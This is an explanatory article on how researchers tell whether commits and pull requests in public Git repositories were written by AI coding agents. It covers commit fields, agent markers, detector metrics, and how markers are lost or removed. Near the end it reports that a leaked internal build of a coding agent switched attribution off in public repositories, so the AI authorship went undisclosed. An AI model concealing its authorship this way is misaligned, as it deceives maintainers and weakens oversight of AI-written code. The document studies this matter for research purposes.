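# Telling whether code in public repositories was written by AI agents

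## What does a public repository record about who made a change?

Agent attribution means working out which changes in a software project came from an AI coding agent and which from a person. A coding agent is a language-model system that takes an instruction, edits files, runs tests and records the result as a change to the project. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent. Agents became ordinary products during 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by October 2025, 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub, the most common platform for hosting code, showed traces of a coding agent.

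Much of the code that AI agents write appears under a human developer's name. This is a problem for researchers measuring how agents affect software, for maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project), and for anyone trying to find out who is responsible for a fault. Some agents identify themselves through their own account or a line in the description of the change. When they don't, an investigator can look for statistical patterns in the text or code, a watermark that the model's developer put in its output, or a record that a tool kept during the work. All of these supplement the record that public repositories already keep of who made each change, in a format older than any coding agent.

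### The fields of a commit

Most public projects keep their history in Git, a version-control system. Its unit is the commit, one recorded change to the project's files. Here is an invented one, without the changed lines themselves:

```
commit 4f1c9e2
Author:     Dana Ruiz <dana@example.org>
AuthorDate: Tue Sep 8 14:02:11 2026 +0200
Commit:     Omar Lindt <omar@example.org>
CommitDate: Thu Sep 10 09:31:40 2026 +0200

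    Reject empty passwords at login

    The form accepted an empty string when the
    password field was missing. Add a check and a test.

    Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
    Signed-off-by: Dana Ruiz <dana@example.org>
```

The string at the top is a shortened identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents, so any change produces a different commit with a different identifier. Below it are the names of the author and the committer. The handbook *Pro Git*, which a contributor quotes in the discussion thread *The difference between author and committer ?*, defines the author as whoever originally wrote the work and the committer as whoever last applied it. The names are the same when developers commit their own work, but differ when a maintainer applies a patch that arrived by e-mail, as Omar did here two days after Dana wrote it, or when somebody else recreates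 the commit on top of newer work.

The commit message contains a subject line, an explanation, and a block of trailers. Each trailer is a key and a value separated by a colon, and Git expects the block at the end of the message, after a blank line. Each project decides what "Signed-off-by" means, but it often means that the signer has the right to submit the code. "Co-authored-by" names an additional author, and several coding agents use it to add their own names.

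The person making a commit can set all of these fields, so they don't establish identity as a login does. According to the manual page for the commit command, Git takes the author and committer from environment variables on the local machine. If those are empty, it uses the name and e-mail address in the user's configuration, and failing that, the computer's user name and host name. The name "has no effect on authentication". Command-line options can also replace the author or the author date, copy both from an older commit, or append any trailer the user types. Dana could have entered Omar's name, or Claude's, and Git would have stored it.

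### What the platform can vouch for

A commit made on a laptop stays there until someone pushes it, that is, uploads it to the hosting platform. Pushing requires an account and credentials, so the platform can record which account pushed the commit. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a log that ties each push, merge and overwriting of history to an authenticated user. That user may not have written the commits.

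The profile picture beside a commit is much weaker evidence of authorship than it looks. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the platform chooses the picture by matching the e-mail address in the commit to the addresses on its users' accounts. Falco's *Git has a feature to "sign" commits, but what is signing* gives an example in which Jen sets her local e-mail address to Seth's, commits, and pushes with her own credentials, and the site displays Seth's name with a link to his profile. A cryptographic signature on the commit can expose this kind of impersonation, and GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* recommends signing for that reason. But a signature identifies the holder of a key, so an agent that runs on Dana's machine with access to Dana's key signs commits as Dana.

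### Pull requests and squash merges

Outside contributors usually cannot push to a project's main branch, the line of history that releases come from. Instead, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits, with a title, a description and a place for discussion. The platform records which account opened the pull request, since opening one requires logging in.

Suppose Dana's pull request has three commits. Claude Code wrote the first two, each with its co-author trailer, and Dana wrote the third by hand to fix a mistake in the second. What the main branch shows afterward depends on how the maintainer merges the pull request. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes the options. An ordinary merge keeps all three commits and adds a fourth that records the merge. "Rebase and merge" also keeps three, but gives them new identifiers and new committer information. A squash merge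 replaces them with a single new commit containing all the changes, so the main branch no longer shows which lines came from Dana and which from the agent.

The squashed commit also gets a new message. The platform suggests a default, which may use the pull request's title, its description or the original commits, depending on the project's settings, and the person merging can edit it. Until December 2019, whoever opened the pull request became the squashed commit's sole author. GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019) announced that every commit author in the pull request would from then on be listed as a co-author. This list doesn't show which changes each author made.

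### Completion, local agent, cloud agent

How much these fields record of a model's involvement depends largely on how the developer uses it. The oldest way is completion, in which a model proposes the rest of the line or the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores the proposal. GitHub (2026) describes a version of Copilot for Visual Studio in which the developer can also accept part of a suggestion with a click, or accept it word by word with a key combination. The developer then commits the code as usual. Ordinarily nothing in the repository distinguishes accepted suggestions from code the developer typed, and Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used such an assistant.

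An agent works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as searching files, editing one or running tests, and the program carries it out and returns the result, until the model signals that it has finished. When this loop runs on the developer's own computer, the agent can commit through the developer's command line, and Git fills in the developer's name from its configuration. The agent may add itself as co-author or, less commonly, appear as the author. Users can arrange the latter themselves. In *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025), the developer Tietze publishes a settings file that sets Git's environment variables to "Claude Code", so that only the agent's commits carry the agent's name. Other developers let the agent edit and then commit by hand, in which case the repository may contain no sign of the agent.

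A cloud agent runs on the provider's servers. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how a developer assigns a task on the website and the agent works in a temporary environment, where it creates a branch, writes the commit messages and pushes. These commits reverse the usual credits by naming Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A trailer links to the session log. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent also signs its commits. This is about as complete as the public record gets, but GitHub decides the order of credit. Automatic release notes used to list such a pull request as the work of @copilot. Since June they have named the developer first, "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release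 notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). Some other agents open pull requests from the account of the user who started the task, so the login the platform records is a person's.

### Degrees of authorship, and what to count

"Written by an agent" can describe code with very different amounts of human involvement. A developer may accept half a line from a completion tool and type everything else. An agent may draft a feature that a person then spends an afternoon reworking, or a person may approve each of the agent's edits as it makes them. Copilot's cloud agent can also start on a schedule, or whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page), and work with nobody watching. The resulting commits may look alike because they record the finished change but usually not how closely anyone supervised it.

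*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Claude Code pull requests in which 45.1% of those merged underwent further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to the project's conventions. It also describes a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. The commits carried no marker, and the available evidence does not settle which account is true.

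Anyone who labels changes must therefore decide how much AI involvement warrants a label, and the thresholds used in tools can be surprising. Visual Studio Code has a setting that adds a trailer to commits naming Copilot as co-author. It's FOSS (2026) reported that the setting's broadest value adds the trailer to every commit that involved any AI interaction, including inline completions. The label is then the same whether a developer accepted part of a suggested line or delegated a whole feature to AI.

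The measured share of agent work depends as much on the unit counted as on the threshold. In Dana's pull request, the agent wrote two of the three commits and perhaps nine lines in ten. If the commits are squashed into one, the agent wrote either all or half of it, depending on how one reads the co-author line. A count by pull request records one item with agent involvement. Horikawa and colleagues collected commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, each of which had received at least one pull request from an agent, so agent involvement is 100% when counted by repository. Between June 2025 and August 2026, recognisable agent work made up about 6% of commits and about 5.5% of changed lines. The commit figure is itself imprecise, because the dataset does not separate squash merges from other commits, and a squash merge may contain a whole pull request.

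### How to read a detector's score

When a commit has no marker, researchers use detectors, which are programs that score each commit and flag those above some threshold. Different measures of a detector's performance can give very different impressions of the same program. Suppose agents wrote 60 of 1,000 commits, so the agent share, or base rate, is 6%. A detector flags 90 commits, and agents wrote 30 of those.

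| | Agent wrote it | Person wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 880 | 910 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision, the fraction of flagged commits that agents wrote, is 30 of 90, or one third. Recall, the fraction of agent commits that the detector flags, is 30 of 60, or one half. The false-positive rate, the fraction of human commits that the detector flags, is 60 of 940, or about 6.4%. Even at this low rate, two thirds of the flagged commits are human, because human commits far outnumber agent commits (940 to 60).

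With agent share *s*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the relation is

precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

The same detector's precision rises to about 89% on a test set that is half agent and half human, and falls to about 7% in a project where agents write one commit in a hundred. A precision figure therefore means little unless the agent share is known, and a balanced test set overstates how precise a detector will be in ordinary repositories.

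AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a commit or on the share of commits made by agents. AUC is therefore a fair way to compare detectors, but a poor guide to what happens when someone acts on a flag. The invented example closely follows a real result. The most precise detector that Horikawa and colleagues ran on their full test set had an AUC of 0.859, but at an agent share of 0.059 its recall was 0.497 and its precision 0.332.

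Summary scores can hide the same weakness. Accuracy, the fraction of all commits labelled correctly, is 91% in the example, but a program that never flags anything would reach 94%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is only 0.40. Some studies report a weighted F1, which averages the separate F1 scores for agent and human commits in proportion to class size. In the example it is about 0.92, nearly all of it from the human commits, which are the majority and easy to label.

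Calculating any of these numbers also requires knowing which changes agents actually wrote. In practice, researchers rely on markers, and "human" means only that they found none. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check that found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in AIDev, a widely used dataset of agent contributions. If 20 of the 60 false alarms in the table were really unmarked agent work, the detector's precision would be five ninths, but researchers scoring it against the markers would still measure one third.

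## Which markers do agents leave, and how much does each one catch?

Bots made commits long before language models could write code. Dependabot, for instance, opens pull requests to update libraries, and other bots run tests or welcome newcomers. These bots distort estimates of team size and productivity, so researchers built detectors to find and exclude them.

*Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (Dey, Mousavi and colleagues, 2020) presents BIMAN, an early bot detector that combines three tests. The name test looks for "bot" in an author's name or e-mail address with no letter directly before or after it, so "dotnet-bot" matches and "Abbot" does not. The message test groups an author's commit messages by similarity and computes 1 − (number of groups ÷ number of messages). An author whose 100 messages follow two templates scores 0.98, and one who never repeats a pattern scores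 0. The third test applies a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to six measures of the files and projects an author touches. Together the tests reached an AUC of 0.9. Dey and colleagues used them to find 461 bots that had made 13.8 million commits, and checked each bot by hand.

In *A Bot Identification Model and Tool Based on GitHub Activity Sequences*, Chidambaram, Decan and Mens compared several later detectors on 860 GitHub accounts, 414 of them bots. BoDeGHa looks for repetitive comments, BoDeGiC for repetitive commit messages, and BotHunter combines names, profiles, activity and text similarity. BotHunter had a weighted F1 of 0.95, against 0.76 for searching names for "bot". BoDeGiC gave no answer for 627 of the accounts because it needs at least ten commits from each. Chidambaram and colleagues also proposed a new detector that uses the sequence of an account's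 actions. They chose its features expecting bots to perform fewer kinds of action than people and to repeat them more.

Coding agents fit these expectations badly. An agent writes a new message for each change and works on whatever the developer asks for, so its messages vary and its files have no fixed type. The detectors also classify whole accounts, and neither "bot" nor "human" is the right label for an account that contains both Claude Code's work and code the developer typed by hand. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) also contrasts bots that are meant to be identifiable with agents whose work developers submit under their own accounts. Most searches for agents therefore use the simplest part of BIMAN, which looks for a name.

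### The markers, one by one

Robbes and colleagues compiled a list of the traces that more than 50 agents leave. They read each tool's documentation, inspected repositories that used it, and ran trial searches on GitHub. In *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), the list had grown to 63 agents, with 79 rules for author and co-author names, 93 for files, 20 for branches and 4 for labels.

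A bot account is the most direct marker. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) shows a commit in Microsoft's azuretre repository with Copilot as its author. Cognition's agent Devin uses the account devin-ai-integration[bot]. GitHub puts "[bot]" in the names of accounts that belong to registered apps, which makes them easy to find. But software can also run ordinary user accounts, and Chidambaram and colleagues point out that GitHub does not distinguish these from people's accounts.

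Co-author trailers are more common. Hora and Robbes cite a commit in the browser-use project that lists a developer as author and Claude as co-author. Its trailer reads "Co-Authored-By:", while GitHub recommends "Co-authored-by:", so a search has to ignore case. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for Anthropic's no-reply address on 20 October 2025 and found about 2.7 million matching commits.

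Tool footers are also part of the commit message, but they are written as a sentence. Claude Code adds "Generated with Claude Code" to the commit message or the pull request description. Replit, a website for building applications, commits its agent's work automatically and adds both the line "Generated by Replit" and a trailer that begins "Replit-Commit-Author:".

Aider, an open-source command-line agent, can add a suffix to the developer's name, which marks the commit while still identifying the developer. A commit that Dana Ruiz made with it would have "Dana Ruiz (aider)" as its author. The earliest example reported in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) is from June 2024, in a small project called code-tracking.

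Branch names and labels are markers on pull requests. An agent usually works on a branch, a separate line of history, and several agents start the branch's name with their own name, as in codex/, cursor/, or copilot/ followed by something like "fix-". In the same October search, the codex/ prefix had about 2.1 million matches and the label "codex" about 2.3 million. Both are conventions, and Codex has a setting that changes the prefix. A commit does not record the branch it was made on, so anyone who studies only the Git history will usually miss the branch name.

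Configuration files contain instructions for an agent, such as how to build the project, which style to follow and how to run the tests. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Copilot reads copilot-instructions.md, and Cursor read .cursorrules before it moved to a folder named .cursor. AGENTS.md began as Codex's file, but by November 2025 the format's website listed 19 agents that supported it, so the file now shows that a project has prepared for some agent, but not which one. Robbes and colleagues left out CONVENTIONS.md, the file that Aider recommends, because most files with that name are for human readers. They did use .gitignore, the list of files that Git should leave out of a project. Among 128,018 projects, 2,606 named an agent's files there and had no other visible agent file.

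These markers nearly always identify the tool but seldom the model. Copilot can run models from several companies and leaves no sign of which one it used, although Aider records the model. Some tools on the lists are not mainly for writing code. CodeRabbit, for example, mainly reviews code, and appears as a co-author when a developer accepts one of its fixes.

### The precision of each marker

Khosravani and Mockus tested most of these markers at the largest scale so far. They used World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other platforms. They compared its snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, merging copies of the same project before counting. The archive holds Git data but not pull requests, so they could not count branch names or labels. They sorted the remaining traces into four types,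 grouping trailers and footers as "message signatures".

The precision estimates come from random samples drawn for each type of trace, agent and snapshot, except the December 2024 snapshot, which was not validated. In total, 495 items were labelled by hand as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

| Type of trace | Typical agent | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands | 100% | 100% |
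| Message signature | Replit, Claude Code | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | Aider | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | Copilot, Cursor | not measured | 92.0% |

The samples are small. For name suffixes, with 38 items per snapshot, the 95% confidence intervals are 63.7 to 88.9% and 72.7 to 94.2%, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance. Khosravani and Mockus also aimed for 30 items from some agents and 8 from others, regardless of how many commits each agent had made, so the share of wrong attributions for any one agent may differ from the 25% implied by a pooled figure of 75%.

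Almost all the errors among the name suffixes came from a rule that was grouped with Aider's suffix and matched the author name "Claude", which is also a common first name. All eight of the commits sampled under that rule in October 2025 were false matches, as were four of eight in April 2026. Without that rule, 30 out of 30 matches were correct in the first snapshot and 29 out of 30 in the second, so matches on "(aider)" are almost always correct. Stricter matching helps only in part. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, accepts a trailer only at the start of a line and a tool's name only as a whole word, but a human co-author called Claude would still match.

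Much of the early shortfall for message signatures came from the search rules. Khosravani and Mockus first searched the October 2025 snapshot for "Generated by Replit" and found four commits, only one of which was correctly identified, a precision of 25%. Checking those four could not have shown how many commits the rule had missed. When they added the "Replit-Commit-Author:" trailer, the count rose to 312,705. Excluding Replit raised the precision of message signatures from 77.6% to 86.2%.

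They also had to correct other plausible search rules. A search for "codex" matched people's commits involving unrelated repositories or data fields of that name, so they narrowed it to "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli". They dropped two markers that did not appear in the archive, a Codex bot address and the name suffix "[cursor]". For Claude Code and Devin, they made the search for bot accounts case-insensitive.

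After these changes, the census still shows no commits by Cursor because its rules miss them. Robbes and colleagues had found about 40,700 commits on GitHub with the address cursoragent@cursor.com in October 2025.

A correct match also does not show what the agent did. Khosravani and Mockus judged 146 message signatures correct, and classed seven of them as commits that a person wrote with an agent as co-author and the rest as mainly the agent's work. This split is rough because they had only the commit and its message, with no record of the session. They recommend treating all such commits as involving an agent.

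Robbes and colleagues obtained higher precision when they checked about 400 each of pull requests, commits and files. One of 398 pull requests and 8 of 397 commits were false positives. Another 19 commits were borderline, mostly small fixes from code review. No file was clearly a false positive, though 15 were borderline. But they drew every item from projects that had both an agent's files and marked commits, where a commit by "Claude" is very likely to be the agent's. Across 180 million repositories, where the agent share is lower, the same rule will match many more people named Claude.

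### How much each marker finds

Bot accounts are the most reliable marker, but for some agents they identify very few commits. Khosravani and Mockus used bot accounts and message signatures together to identify 850,157 commits by Claude Code in the October 2025 snapshot. The bot account alone identified 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, and the share was 4.0% in the April 2026 snapshot. It is low because Claude Code normally leaves the developer as the author and adds itself in the commit message. A study that relied on bot accounts would have ranked Claude Code fifth among agents in October 2025, while the fuller search ranked it second.

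This 3.3% is a relative recall, since the denominator contains only commits in which somebody found a marker. Commits without a marker are missing from both numbers, and nobody knows how many there are. The count of marked commits is also uncertain. GitHub's search found about three times as many matches for Anthropic's address as there are Claude Code commits in the census. For Copilot's two author names, it found at most 225,500 matches, a fifth of the 1,127,201 commits in the census. The two sources cover different collections and follow different rules, so neither is a complete list that could be used to test the other.

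Searching for configuration files turns up a different group of projects. Of the 50 files that Khosravani and Mockus checked, 92.0% were for the agent in question, but a genuine file only shows that somebody prepared the project for that agent. To see how often projects went on to use the agent, they searched the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 snapshot for commits marked as Claude's, and found some in 13,407 (63.6%).

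Two other studies support this. Robbes and colleagues found marked commits in 64.5% of the projects that had agent files. Hora and Robbes found them in 1,219 of 2,168 such projects (56%) written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In the remaining projects, developers may have tried an agent and given it up, may commit its work by hand, or may have switched the markers off. A configuration file doesn't show which of these happened, or which of a project's changes an agent made.

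Searching only for agent files would also miss many projects that use agents. Robbes and colleagues found marked commits in 12,951 (11.5%) of the 112,551 projects without an agent file, slightly more than the 12,861 projects that had one.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

The choice between commits and pull requests matters as much as the choice of marker. The main collection of agents' pull requests is AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version, which runs to 1 August 2025 and has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

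AIDev covers five agents and uses a different search to find each one. The table gives the search rules from AIDev's original version, the pull request counts from its later version, and the number of marked commits that Khosravani and Mockus counted in October 2025.

| Agent | Rule for finding its pull requests | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits in the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | branch starts with codex/ | 814,522 | 843 |
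| Copilot | branch starts with copilot/, and the account is Copilot's | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | branch starts with cursor/ | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | author is devin-ai-integration[bot] | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests from these five agents, and Claude Code for about 0.5%. Counting commits instead puts Copilot first and Claude Code second, with almost none from Codex.

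The difference comes from how developers use the two tools. In the period that AIDev covers, a developer typically gave Codex a task in the cloud and received a pull request. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them, while Copilot and Devin have their own accounts. The branch name is therefore often the only public sign of Codex, and it stays with the pull request when the commits enter the main branch. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the missing commits to squash merges. Robbes and colleagues give the simpler explanation that Codex does not sign its commits. If so, most of its commits would be unmarked however the maintainer merged them.

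Claude Code at first ran on the developer's computer and committed there, with a trailer. According to Robbes and colleagues, its workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, eight weeks after AIDev's last entry. Developers could still open pull requests themselves, but AIDev's original rule finds these only if the text contains the co-author line, so it misses any description that has only the footer "Generated with Claude Code". The 5,137 pull requests are therefore a poor measure of how many people used Claude Code, even in early 2025.

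Searching commits and searching pull requests also turn up different repositories. Khosravani and Mockus restricted their Claude Code commits to AIDev's period and found 7,102 repositories, compared with 1,915 in AIDev. The pull request search missed 79% of the repositories found through commits. AIDev also has 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, and the commit search found 37 of them. Devin leaves markers in both commits and pull requests, and the commit search found 3,657 of its 4,747 repositories in AIDev.

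One way to find the commits this misses is to classify them by their pull request. When Robbes and colleagues recognised an agent's pull request by its branch or label, they marked all the commits in it by the pull request's author as AI-assisted and traced them into the main branch. This recovers much of Codex's work, but it also marks anything the developer added by hand to the same pull request. A squash merge is marked as entirely AI-assisted even if the agent wrote only part of it.

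The detection method also affects what kind of work agents appear to do. Many projects begin the title of a commit or pull request with a tag, such as "feat:" for a new feature or "fix:" for a repair. Khosravani and Mockus classified Devin's pull requests and commits by these tags. Features made up 45% of its tagged pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. They conclude that whether an agent seems to build or maintain software depends more on how developers deploy it than on the agent itself.

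The reversal is large, but their data do not rule out a more ordinary explanation, which is that pull requests and commits may count the same work differently. If Devin opens a pull request titled "feat: add export", with one commit that adds the feature and three that repair it, a count of pull requests records one feature, while a count of commits records one feature and three fixes. The two samples also come from different repositories and periods. The pull requests date from before August 2025, and the commits from December 2025 to April 2026. The comparison does show that one kind of record alone is not enough to tell what work an agent typically does.

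### Why perfect precision leaves recall unknown

Hora and Robbes report the best result for any marker. They collected over 1.2 million commits from 2025 and flagged the 48,563 that had "claude", "cursor", "copilot" or the name of another popular agent in the author or co-author fields. They checked 500 of these by hand, and all 500 had been flagged correctly. If the sample was random, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%, because at that rate a sample of 500 would be free of errors only about one time in twenty. As in the check by Robbes and colleagues, the repositories all had an agent's configuration file, which makes it less likely that a flagged commit came from a person named Claude.

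The check covers only commits that had a marker. Recall also depends on the other 1.15 million or so, which Hora and Robbes treated as non-agent commits and did not need to inspect to answer their question about testing. If agents wrote 1% of those, the markers caught about 81% of all agent commits, but if agents wrote 10%, the markers caught only about 30%. Precision would be 100% in both cases, so inspecting another 500 flagged commits would not help distinguish them.

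Measuring recall requires knowing from another source which commits an agent made, and the people who ran the agents sometimes know. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) includes an audit of a repository that people and agents built together. Of its 2,778 commits, 788 (28.4%) carried an agent's name, but early in the project agents also committed under the developers' own names without a trailer.

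## How do markers get lost, removed or put on the wrong work?

An agent's commit may lack a marker because nobody set one up, somebody switched it off or deleted it, or a merge dropped it. The agent's work is then counted as human, which lowers recall. A marker on work that no agent did lowers precision. The clearest example so far began in April 2026, when a popular code editor started adding Copilot's name to commits in which Copilot had no part. An earlier example was a developer whose first name, Claude, matched an agent's.

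### A repository where agents made every commit

The best measurement of lost markers comes from the formal-proof repository in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, because the team knows who made the commits. Between March and June 2026, the team used several agents to translate a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People set the objectives, resolved differences between the published proof and the formal one, and inspected the final statements. Language-model sessions wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and made all 2,778 commits.

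A perfect marker search would therefore flag every commit. The team looked for agent names in the author field and in co-author trailers, and found this:

| What the commit shows | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent-named account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A human author and an agent co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| A human author and no agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

Every marked commit here came from an agent, but only 28.4% of agent commits had markers. Searching only for agent-named accounts would have found one agent commit in six, a higher share than the 3.3% of marked Claude Code commits that can be identified by bot accounts across public repositories. A researcher who treated the unmarked commits as human work would have mislabeled 1,990 agent commits.

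This happened because, in the project's early phase, the agents ran in terminals on the developers' own computers, inherited the developers' Git credentials and committed without trailers. The team gave the agents their own identities and trailers only later. The team doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since it made the history public and reported the figure itself.

GitHub's record of who was logged in did not help identify the agents' work either. Ordinary user accounts posted 782 of the project's 790 replies to review comments on particular lines of code, but agents running under the developers' credentials wrote all of those 782 replies.

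The 28.4% would be a poor correction factor for other projects because it depends on how much work this team did before configuring the markers. It also doesn't account for tags such as "[claude-review-fix]", which agents put in the subject line when they repaired failing pull requests. A search for those tags might find some of the 1,990. The statement that agents made every commit rests on the team's own knowledge of how it worked. An outsider could not match each commit to a session because the surviving usage logs are incomplete, with no date for about 6.5 billion of the 30 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

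The project also used those subject-line tags to stop agents from repairing each other's repairs indefinitely. Its automation halted after five tagged commits in a row, and any untagged commit reset the count. If an agent failed to add the tag, the automation would have allowed more commits before halting.

A missing marker can be only weak evidence that a human wrote a commit. For illustration, suppose that agents write 200 of 1,000 commits in another project, that markers identify 28.4% of those, and that no human commit has one. About 143 agent commits and 800 human commits are then unmarked. The chance that an agent wrote a given commit is 20% before checking for a marker and 15% after finding none. If markers identified 90% of agent commits, it would drop to 2.4%.

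### Squash merges and copied code

An agent's marker can disappear when a maintainer merges the work. If the maintainer squashes the three commits in Dana's pull request into one, whether Claude's two trailers survive depends on how the project's settings build the new commit message. If they use the original commit messages, the trailers' text can survive, though possibly in the middle of the new message, where a text search would find it but Git would not read it as a trailer. If they use the pull request's title and description, a tool footer in the description survives, but a line that appeared only in the commits may not.

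GitHub's announced rule is to credit every commit author when it squashes commits, which keeps the credit for agents that commit under their own account. Claude was only a co-author of Dana's commits, so the rule alone does not cover Claude.

There is no good measurement of how many markers squashing destroys. Codex is nearly absent from the commit census, but that may be because it didn't sign its commits in the first place. The proof repository suggests that squashing can be common. Its team had merged 1,790 pull requests by the time of the audit. An ordinary merge adds at least two commits to the main branch, one with the work and one recording the merge, so 1,790 ordinary merges would have produced at least 3,580 commits. The history has 2,778. If all the pull requests ended up in that history, the team must have squashed or rebased at least 800 of them. The published counts don't show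 how many trailers were lost as a result.

Some agent work never gets a marker, because agents usually add one only when they write the commit message themselves. A developer might commit an agent's edits by hand or paste in a function from a chatbot in a browser. If the developer moves a function that Claude Code drafted into a project where Codex makes the commit, any trailer would name Codex. Git has no field for where the text in a file came from, so some newer tools keep a separate record while the code is being written, in a form meant to survive merging.

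### Settings and defaults

Most agents also let users choose whether to leave a marker. Few people change a setting they don't know about, so the default has a large effect on whether a marker appears.

Claude Code marks its work unless a user turns this off. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 lists a setting, on by default, that adds a co-author line for Claude to commits and pull requests. By May 2026 a newer setting had replaced it, according to brewpirate's *attribution output*, a third-party copy of the documentation. The newer setting has separate texts for commits and pull requests, and users can reword or switch off either one. The default text for commits is the footer "Generated with Claude Code" and a co-author trailer that also names the model, such as "Claude Sonnet 4.6". The default for pull requests is only the footer. Naming the model helps researchers, since most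 markers identify only the tool, but a search for the exact co-author name "Claude" will miss these commits.

Rewording the trailer can hide a commit from researchers even if the trailer still discloses AI use. In the documentation's example, the trailer credits a co-author called "AI" at a placeholder address. That tells readers that AI was involved, but a search for Claude will not find the commit.

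Codex commits used to look exactly like their user's own work, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI merged a change that lets the command-line version of Codex add itself as a co-author. Earlier prototypes used a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically, in this case just before it saves a commit message. The version OpenAI adopted instead uses a prompt to instruct the model to write the trailer. Unlike a hook, which adds the trailer every time, a model can leave it out, so some Codex commits may lack it even where the user wants it. Vaughan expects models to comply nearly always but gives no measurement.

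Sources conflict on whether Codex adds a trailer by default. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting that changes the trailer's text or disables "automatic attribution", which implies that the trailer is on by default. Vaughan stated this outright in a March article. But Vaughan's *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (2026), published in June, lists the feature that adds the trailer as off by default. Both accounts could be right if the setting only supplies the wording and the feature has to be switched on separately. OpenAI may also have changed the default between March and June.

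Users' reports are more consistent with Codex adding few or no markers. According to Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, Codex commits under the user's personal Git identity unless the user configures a separate one. This doesn't establish whether it adds a trailer. In the forum thread *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, someone studying AI-assisted commits reports finding no attribution on Codex commits, though those commits may predate the February change. For now, it would be unwise to treat an unmarked commit, whatever its date, as evidence that Codex didn't write it.

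Copilot's marker depends on where the agent runs. The cloud agent commits as Copilot regardless of the developer's Git configuration. In Visual Studio Code, a setting controls the marker, and Microsoft changed that setting's default three times in the spring of 2026.

Differences like these distort any ranking of agents by their marked commits. They probably explain part of Claude Code's huge lead over Codex in the census of October 2025, when Claude Code signed its commits by default and Codex had no trailer to add. Employers can't easily correct the imbalance by making Codex sign its commits. Vaughan found that, as of March 2026, the policy file administrators use to control Codex could not enforce attribution. A project can include its own Codex settings, but Codex loads them only if the user has marked the project as trusted.

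Source code that leaked in 2026 showed that an internal build of Anthropic's coding agent left attribution off when it worked in public repositories. The stated reason was to protect internal information, but critics objected that this kept projects from knowing that an AI had written the code they received.

### A project that rejects markers

A project's rules can override a contributor's settings. Some projects require a line disclosing AI use, but ComfyUI, an open-source program for generating images, requires contributors to remove such lines. Byrne's *ci* (2026), a commit of 16 March, introduced this rule by adding an automated check on pull requests. The check searches every commit in the pull request for co-author trailers from known coding agents, including Claude, Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Aider, Devin and Gemini. If it finds one, it fails and gives the contributor instructions for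 removing the line by rewriting the commits.

The check looks only at trailers, so a contributor may submit a change that Claude wrote entirely, as long as Claude is not listed as co-author. Byrne gives no reason for the rule. A project might want to keep software out of its list of contributors, or might be wary of naming a machine as an author while copyright law on AI output is unsettled, but these are guesses.

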